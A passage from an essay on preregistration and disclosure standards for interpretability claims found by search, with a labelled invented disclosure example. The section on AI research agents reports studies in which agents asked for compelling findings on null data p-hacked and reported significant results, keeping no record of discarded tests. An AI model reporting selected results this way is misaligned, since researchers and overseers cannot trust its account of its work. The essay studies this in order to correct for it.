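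The paper stated that the authors had preregistered all of its analyses. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman looked through the project's public files and found two analysis plans (*of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, 2023). The 2018 plan described an analysis that ended up in the appendix, and the 2019 plan described exploratory analyses that weren't in the paper. Neither seemed to cover the main result.

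Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer explained the mismatch in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (2024). The project originally tested whether merely studying a phenomenon could make its effect shrink. The results didn't support this "decline effect", and the project's authors moved most of that analysis to the supplement. They built the published article around replicability instead, without having preregistered how they would measure it.

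Protzko and colleagues had many choices about how to measure replication. They counted a replication as successful if it was statistically significant in the predicted direction, even if it didn't agree with the earlier confirmation study. They also included teams' replications of their own effects. Either choice might be defensible, but without a plan readers couldn't tell whether it was made before the authors saw the results. These choices also make it difficult to compare the 86% with other estimates. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in 2026, 55% of 274 claims replicated.

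*Nature Human Behaviour* warned readers about the criticisms in December 2023 and retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice cited a lack of preregistration for the measures and analyses behind the title's claim, "against statements asserting preregistration in the published article". According to the notice, the authors had also chosen measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. Hill (2024) reports in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* that the authors said they were embarrassed by their "elementary errors".

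Hullman later served as a reviewer in the journal's investigation. The paper also claimed to have preregistered its pilot studies, but in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), she recounts looking for those preregistrations and finding only a handful. Two reviewers had asked for more detail about the pilots before the paper came out. Hullman suspects that the authors' reputation made reviewers less inclined to look for the plan.

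Preregistering every analysis would have fixed only part of the problem with the study by Protzko and colleagues. As Bak-Coleman and Devezer point out, the study was observational, so it couldn't show that rigorous methods had caused the high replication rate.

On the other hand, the public files allowed Bak-Coleman and Devezer to expose the false statement about preregistration. If the authors had called the analysis "planned" and deposited nothing, the critics would have had much less evidence. This seems to me the best argument for preregistration in the episode, though an embarrassing one.

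### Publishing without an editor

Interpretability researchers can post a preprint, and AI companies can publish findings on their own websites, without any editor comparing the labels with a plan. This may matter less than expected for ordinary preregistration. *Psychological Science* awarded its badges without reviewing the plans, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published a claim about preregistration that the deposited plans didn't support. In both cases, outsiders compared the papers with the plans after publication, and they can do the same for a preprint just as easily.

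Interpretability plans may be easier to check than psychology plans. Claesen and colleagues struggled with papers whose terminology differed from the plan's, such as "racial bias" where the plan said "racial prejudice". An interpretability researcher can include the analysis script, the prompts and the random seed in the plan. If the model is public, anyone can then run the script and see whether it produces the published result. That still wouldn't reveal the searches the researcher ran before writing the script.

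Registered Reports would be harder to copy in interpretability. They depend on a journal's promise to publish, which researchers don't need if they can post anything as a preprint. If that promise is what makes the format work, the benefit may be small. Researchers would still have reasons not to post a null result, such as the time it takes to write up, and a company may not want to announce that its method failed. Waiting for reviewers is also more of a burden when the experiment is quick. For Zhang and colleagues' project on noun families, even a week's wait would have been far longer than the computing time.

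Peer Community In Registered Reports (PCI RR) organises reviews of plans independently of any one journal and keeps a list of journals that are friendly to the format. Authors also state how much of the data they have already seen, and one possible answer is that they have downloaded some of the data but not yet observed any of it. That answer would suit a researcher who has had GPT-2 small on a laptop for years but has never recorded its activations on a particular set of prompts, though it still relies on the researcher's honesty.

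A preprint server could also require authors to state whether they had an analysis plan and where to find it, without asking for a full review. A company could require the same of its own researchers, but if it checked the answers itself, that wouldn't count as independent certification. Grant and colleagues reworded their guidelines to refer to researchers and studies instead of journals, partly so that funders, research organisations and preprint servers could adopt them.

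A few interpretability researchers already report more fully than most of the psychologists in Claesen and colleagues' sample. Mahale logged every deviation, and Guo and colleagues listed which analyses were post hoc. But they did so voluntarily, and volunteers are likely to be unusually careful. Even so, most of psychology's first badge winners, who were also volunteers, left something out of their reports.

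### Continuous public review

Lan and colleagues want to organise the kind of outside scrutiny that exposed the problems in Protzko and colleagues' paper. They propose a public platform to supplement peer review, where researchers could post replications, criticisms, and negative or partial results at any time and revise them later. Much of this discussion already happens on forums, social media and Discord servers, but it is scattered, and some of it disappears when someone deletes a thread.

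The platform would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. Lan and colleagues suggest that it could also help auditors check whether a hypothesis was preregistered or post hoc, and whether a conclusion rests on selected evidence. AI agents would do much of the tracing and rerun the papers' code, and people would check their work.

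A platform that can add warnings to published papers has an advantage over a label, which authors attach once. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues explained the group-operation networks after both earlier papers had appeared, so no label on those papers could have reflected the new explanation. A platform could have added a warning to both. But warnings would do little about searches that nobody reported.

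It also needs people willing to do the work. The investigation of Protzko and colleagues' paper took more than seven months, and Hullman first became interested because of the irony that a paper on rigour had these problems. An ordinary preprint about a feature in GPT-2 small won't attract that kind of attention. Lan and colleagues hope to motivate reviewers with public profiles and credit for small contributions, much as programmers build a reputation on GitHub. They acknowledge that they have no users yet and plan to gauge interest through surveys and workshops.

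Lan and colleagues expect the discussions to produce guidelines over time, as happened in biology with a standard for the minimum information to report about microarray experiments, which measure thousands of genes at once. Each guideline would begin as a public proposal, with evidence for and against it, and stay open to revision. Lan and colleagues don't want researchers to treat the guidelines as a definitive test of quality, because a study that passes a checklist can give a "false sense of rigor". They want "guides, not doctrines", and think nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tested and improved it.

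Psychology's experience supports the warning. The badge was for having a plan, so authors could truthfully claim it even if the plan was vague or they hadn't followed it. An interpretability checklist with only the question "Is this claim planned or exploratory?" would be just as easy to satisfy. Researchers would find it harder to give an uninformative answer if they had to report how many features they ranked, and a reader with the code could check at least part of that answer.

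## A disclosure format for claims found by search

A format for disclosing claims found by search could have seven fields, which authors would fill in for each main claim in a paper. Nobody has proposed the whole format, but each field adapts something researchers have already suggested or tried.

### The seven fields

Authors first state the claim and its type. A descriptive claim concerns what a component responds to, a predictive claim what researchers can forecast from it, and a causal claim what happens when they change it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and Lin and Liu both call for papers to state which type of claim they make. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate the difference with a chat model that refuses some requests. Researchers who can predict refusals from one layer's activations may say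 that the layer contains this information, but not that it computes the decision. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they may claim that effect, but only for the conditions they tested. APA's label "exploratory" could apply to all of these claims.

The next field is the claim's status: planned primary, planned secondary, exploratory, or exploratory then tested on held-out data. The first three are APA's labels, from Appelbaum and colleagues, and the last describes what Zhang and colleagues did with their noun families. With only APA's labels, authors would have to call such a claim "planned", which would hide that it was found by search, or "exploratory", which would leave out the later test.

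Authors then state what they had seen when they fixed the claim. This adapts Mahale's log, which gives the timing of each decision. Before locking the plan, Mahale had tried the threshold rule on a small sample and seen that it rejected many more circuits under some metrics than others. Because Mahale disclosed this, readers know that the plan was made with some knowledge of the results, which they could not have learned from the word "planned" alone.

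The search record extends the pilot-history field in Vaccaro's template to features and circuits. It could also borrow from a diagram that Appelbaum and colleagues recommend for experiments, which shows how many people the researchers assessed, how many they excluded and why, and how many they analysed. For features, the record could show how many the researchers ranked, read, labelled and tested, which an APA label does not show.

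For the test after selection, authors report a result from data not used in the search, as Guo and colleagues did, and a null comparison. Lan and colleagues also want auditors to check for null comparisons. Readers could learn from an APA label that authors had planned a test, but not whether a random network would have passed it.

Authors also list the other analyses they tried on the selected claim. Mahale proposes a strict version for companies that file circuit claims with a regulator. The company would list every analysis choice that a competent analyst could defend, cite a source for each, run all the combinations and report what share of them support the claim. Most papers could include only a few alternative analyses. Vaccaro points out that planning to test three models and reporting all three gives much stronger evidence than testing six and reporting the three that worked.

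Finally, authors state the main assumption behind any causal reading and what finding would count against it, in a sentence or two instead of Lin and Liu's numbered section of assumptions. APA's labels don't address such assumptions. For an autoencoder, the assumption might be that its features are the ones the model uses, rather than one of many ways to divide up the activations. Lin and Liu cite an experiment that makes this doubtful, in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

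### A completed example

Everything in this example is invented, including the feature and the results. Some researchers search a small language model for a feature that responds to legal texts. Their separation score is the chance that a feature is more active on a random legal prompt than on a random prompt of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In their paper, they include this disclosure:

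| Field | Disclosure (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim and type | Feature 9,302 is more active on legal texts than on other texts. Descriptive. |
| Status | Exploratory, then tested on held-out data. |
| What we had seen | We chose the feature, its label and a pass mark of 0.80 after seeing all the results on 2,000 discovery prompts. We deposited the plan on 3 March and collected new prompts on 5 March. |
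| Search record | We ranked all 16,384 features in one dictionary by how well they separated 1,000 legal prompts from 1,000 others. We read the top texts for the first 50 and labelled the one with the clearest pattern, which had ranked third with a score of 0.93. We had already ranked the features once on 500 other prompts, but dropped that set because its legal texts were all contracts. |
| Test after selection | On 1,000 new prompts, half of them legal, the feature scored 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.93). We compared it with 99 random features that are active about as often. The best of these scored 0.66 (p = 0.01). |
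| Other analyses | Planned: using the highest activation in each prompt instead of the average gave 0.89. Unplanned: against the 100 new prompts that were formal but not legal, such as insurance letters, the score was 0.74. Unplanned: we ablated the feature and measured how much less likely the model was to write legal terms. Of the 99 random features, 31 had at least as large an effect (p = 0.32). |
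| Main causal assumption | We make no causal claim. To conclude that the model doesn't use this feature, we would have to assume that no other feature takes over when we ablate it. We did not test this. Finding such a backup would count against it. |

Readers can use the search record to check whether luck explains the result. With 2,000 prompts, the best of 16,384 unrelated features would score about 0.55 on average, so a score of 0.93 is far too high to be luck. If the paper had only labelled the result "exploratory", readers might have been more sceptical than necessary.

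The feature may partly be responding to formal language, which gives readers a better reason to doubt its label. The test's 500 non-legal prompts included 100 formal ones. The feature scored 0.95 at separating legal prompts from the other 400, but only 0.74 at separating them from the formal ones. Calling the finding "planned" or "exploratory" would not have revealed this difference.

The p-value makes the comparison with random features look stronger than it is. If the dictionary contains any features related to legal texts, a feature near the top of the ranking should easily beat 99 random ones. The comparison shows that feature 9,302 is unusual, but not that it reflects anything the model learned. A harder test would repeat the whole search on a version of the model with random weights.

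### A hypothesis revised over many rounds

Suppose the researchers now change the label from "legal texts" to "formal official prose". The new label may well be better, but the claim is exploratory again because they based it on the 1,000 new prompts. Those prompts are now discovery data, so the researchers need different prompts to test the new label.

Authors who go through many such rounds should fill in the form for the final version of the claim. They should report all the data they saw before the last revision, how many versions they tested, and why they changed each one. Each version tested is another chance for a false claim to pass by luck, and readers can't allow for this if the paper describes only the final version.

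Under Vaccaro's template, some revisions can still count as planned if researchers write down in advance how they will respond to early results, for example by lengthening a prompt by 500 tokens if accuracy is below 20%. The researchers in the invented example could have planned to switch to "formal official prose" if the feature scored below 0.80 against formal texts, and reserved a second set of prompts to test that description. This works only for problems researchers can foresee, and they probably won't foresee many with an unfamiliar feature.

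### A label written by an automated explainer

When a language model writes a feature's label, the researchers may not have looked at any activations themselves. The form should count the model as one of the researchers, because it was given the activations, and the researchers should list the texts it was given. They should also report the date of the label separately from the date they chose the feature. For example, Neuronpedia's description of feature 17,491 was older than the study that selected the feature.

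The search may also be larger than it looks. An explainer can describe all 16,384 features overnight, and the authors can then publish only the 20 most striking descriptions. If it writes five descriptions of each feature and a scoring program keeps the best, that is another search. The authors should report how many descriptions the explainer wrote, how many passed the scoring test and how they chose the ones in the paper. Vaccaro asks researchers who use a language model as a judge to fix its version and exact instructions in advance and say how they will handle refusals, and the same rules would suit explainers.

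The disclosure should list the type of claim as descriptive or predictive because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, a description that predicts when a feature will be active doesn't confirm that the feature has a causal role. For the null comparison, researchers could run the same explainer on a model with random weights, since Heap and colleagues found that such models can get scores similar to those of trained models.

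The format can't establish whether the explainer's training data already described the feature. GPT-2 small is so well studied that a recent language model's training data probably includes descriptions of its circuits, and nobody can easily list everything in that data.

### A circuit traced on a single prompt

A claim about how a model handled one prompt can't be tested on new prompts, because it covers only that prompt. Joshi and colleagues would let researchers say that a certain change would have altered the output on that prompt, but not that it would do the same on others. After selecting the claim, researchers could test it on the same prompt with an intervention they did not use to build the circuit. They should state what effect they expect before running it.

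The researchers may have traced 40 prompts and published the one with the neatest diagram. This is a bigger risk than sampling luck, since a model usually produces the same activations each time it runs on the same prompt. The search record should therefore state how many prompts they traced and why they chose this one.

Guo and colleagues do this for an example at the start of their paper. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that their discovery method ranked first barely changed that probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They state in the caption that the example is post hoc, because they wrote the rule for choosing it after seeing the overall results, and only this example met the rule. This disclosure tells readers not to count the example as a test, though it illustrates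 the argument well.

The researcher's settings can also change a circuit traced on one prompt. *CIRCUS* (2026) traces the circuit under many settings, counts how often each connection appears, and sorts the connections into core, contingent and noise. Researchers could report these groups under "other analyses" and describe only the core as the circuit. However, the groups depend on which settings the researchers include, and *CIRCUS* tests the method only on short factual prompts in models with one or two billion parameters.

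If the authors want to claim that the model answers all questions about languages this way, they need more prompts. They should also test whether the circuits do the same computation, since Makou and colleagues found that circuits can do so even when they look different.

### A search run by AI agents

AI agents can test hypotheses much faster than people can. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an agent that tries many tests and reports the one that passes is p-hacking "whether or not it represents the act to itself", and typical systems keep no record of the discarded comparisons.

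In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result 54% to 98% of the time. Some tried to correct for multiple comparisons, but this didn't solve the problem because they had also used the data to decide which comparisons to count.

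Unlike a person, an agent can be reset and made to start again with no memory of what it found. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data and calculate

λ = (how often it chooses the analysis when the p-value looks at least as good as the original) / (how often it chooses the analysis overall)

If λ is 1, the agent's choice doesn't depend on how good the result looks. The corrected p-value is λ times the original, so with λ = 2.4, a p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.07. In one of the paper's applications, an agent tried to restrain its own search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. The search record therefore needs more than the agent's own account of its search.

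The correction doesn't cover choices made by a person who reads the results and changes the instructions, because nobody can rerun that person's decisions. Gunsilius and colleagues tested it on economic and social data, and new data of that kind are harder to collect than new prompts.

Agents could in principle keep much better records than people do. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes instructions for a team of agents to maintain a shared registry. Each entry has a hypothesis, the data split, the test, the outputs and a status, such as supported or falsified. That covers much of the seven-field format. But readers won't go through thousands of entries, so a paper that reports claims from such a registry should give the totals and the rule used to select them, and attach the full log.

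Researchers could test the most promising hypotheses on prompts that the agents have never had access to. They could also have the agents try to disprove the ones that pass. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) shows how easily agents produce conflicting but plausible hypotheses from the same data, and recommends using agents to look for experiments that would prove a claim wrong.

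### What venues ask for now

No conference, journal or laboratory appears to have adopted a format like this for interpretability. Lan and colleagues write that the field still lacks a widely accepted and consistently enforced way to audit its experiments, although leading experts check their own studies carefully.

The closest existing format is probably the checklist of NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences. Authors have to answer 16 questions with yes, no or not applicable, and give a short reason. The conference rejects papers without a checklist, but a "no" answer is usually not grounds for rejection. The questions cover error bars, how authors chose their data splits, and what happens if their assumptions fail, but not whether a hypothesis came before the results.

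One guideline does call for researchers to disclose whether the project needed more computing than the paper reports, for instance because of failed experiments. This gives a rough record of the search, but it would miss most feature searches, because once someone has recorded the activations, ranking 16,384 features takes almost no more computing than scoring one.

BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026), from a workshop on interpreting language models, comes closer to the format's field for null comparisons. It invites short papers that reproduce well-known findings, and encourages random baselines, effect sizes, and tests on other models and datasets. But this applies to a special track, so papers that first report a finding needn't include any of these. NeurIPS also lets researchers submit a paper under the heading "Negative Results", and has invited replications of published claims. These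 categories describe whole papers and don't show how researchers arrived at each claim.

### What it would cost authors

Appelbaum and colleagues expected their standards to become "routine and minimally burdensome", because researchers should already have the information. This holds for the search record if software logs every run. Authors who have to reconstruct six months of work from memory will be slow and make mistakes.

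The invented disclosure runs to about 300 words, so a paper with ten claims would need 3,000 words of disclosures. These could go in an appendix, which NeurIPS doesn't count towards its nine-page limit, but few reviewers would read all ten. A more sensible rule would require the form only for claims in the abstract.

Most of the fields need no extra computing. Ablating 100 features on 1,000 prompts, as in the example, would take about 100,000 runs, which is little compute for a small model but a lot for a very large one. Authors who don't have the compute for a comparison could leave it out and say so.

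Authors would worry most about looking worse than their competitors. A paper that reports a score of 0.74 on insurance letters seems weaker than one that simply claims a legal feature. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, but authors may not want to rely on that. They would have less to lose if a venue required the form from everyone.

### How authors could game it

Authors could start the log late. If they spend a month trying prompt sets and then open a clean folder, the search record will cover the work in the folder but omit that month. They could also run the held-out test privately before registering it. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier, particularly if they also have to share raw outputs and code.

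Authors could fill in the form truthfully and still choose undemanding tests. They could compare a top-ranked feature with random ones, as in the example, and never try a random network. They could also list only the alternative analyses they expect to agree with their result. Mahale's rule that each option needs a citation makes it harder to invent convenient alternatives, but authors could still leave out inconvenient ones. A reviewer who knows the method could ask for a specific missing test.

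Authors might also tick "descriptive" on the form but make a causal claim in the abstract, such as that the feature "drives" legal language. Lin and Liu exempt papers that frame their claims descriptively, which is fair only if the whole paper keeps to that framing. They also expect some authors to fill the section on assumptions with boilerplate, and want reviewers to be able to distinguish it from real disclosure. A sentence such as "we assume that ablation does not disrupt the model" could go into any paper. Asking authors what result would count against the assumption makes such a sentence harder to reuse.
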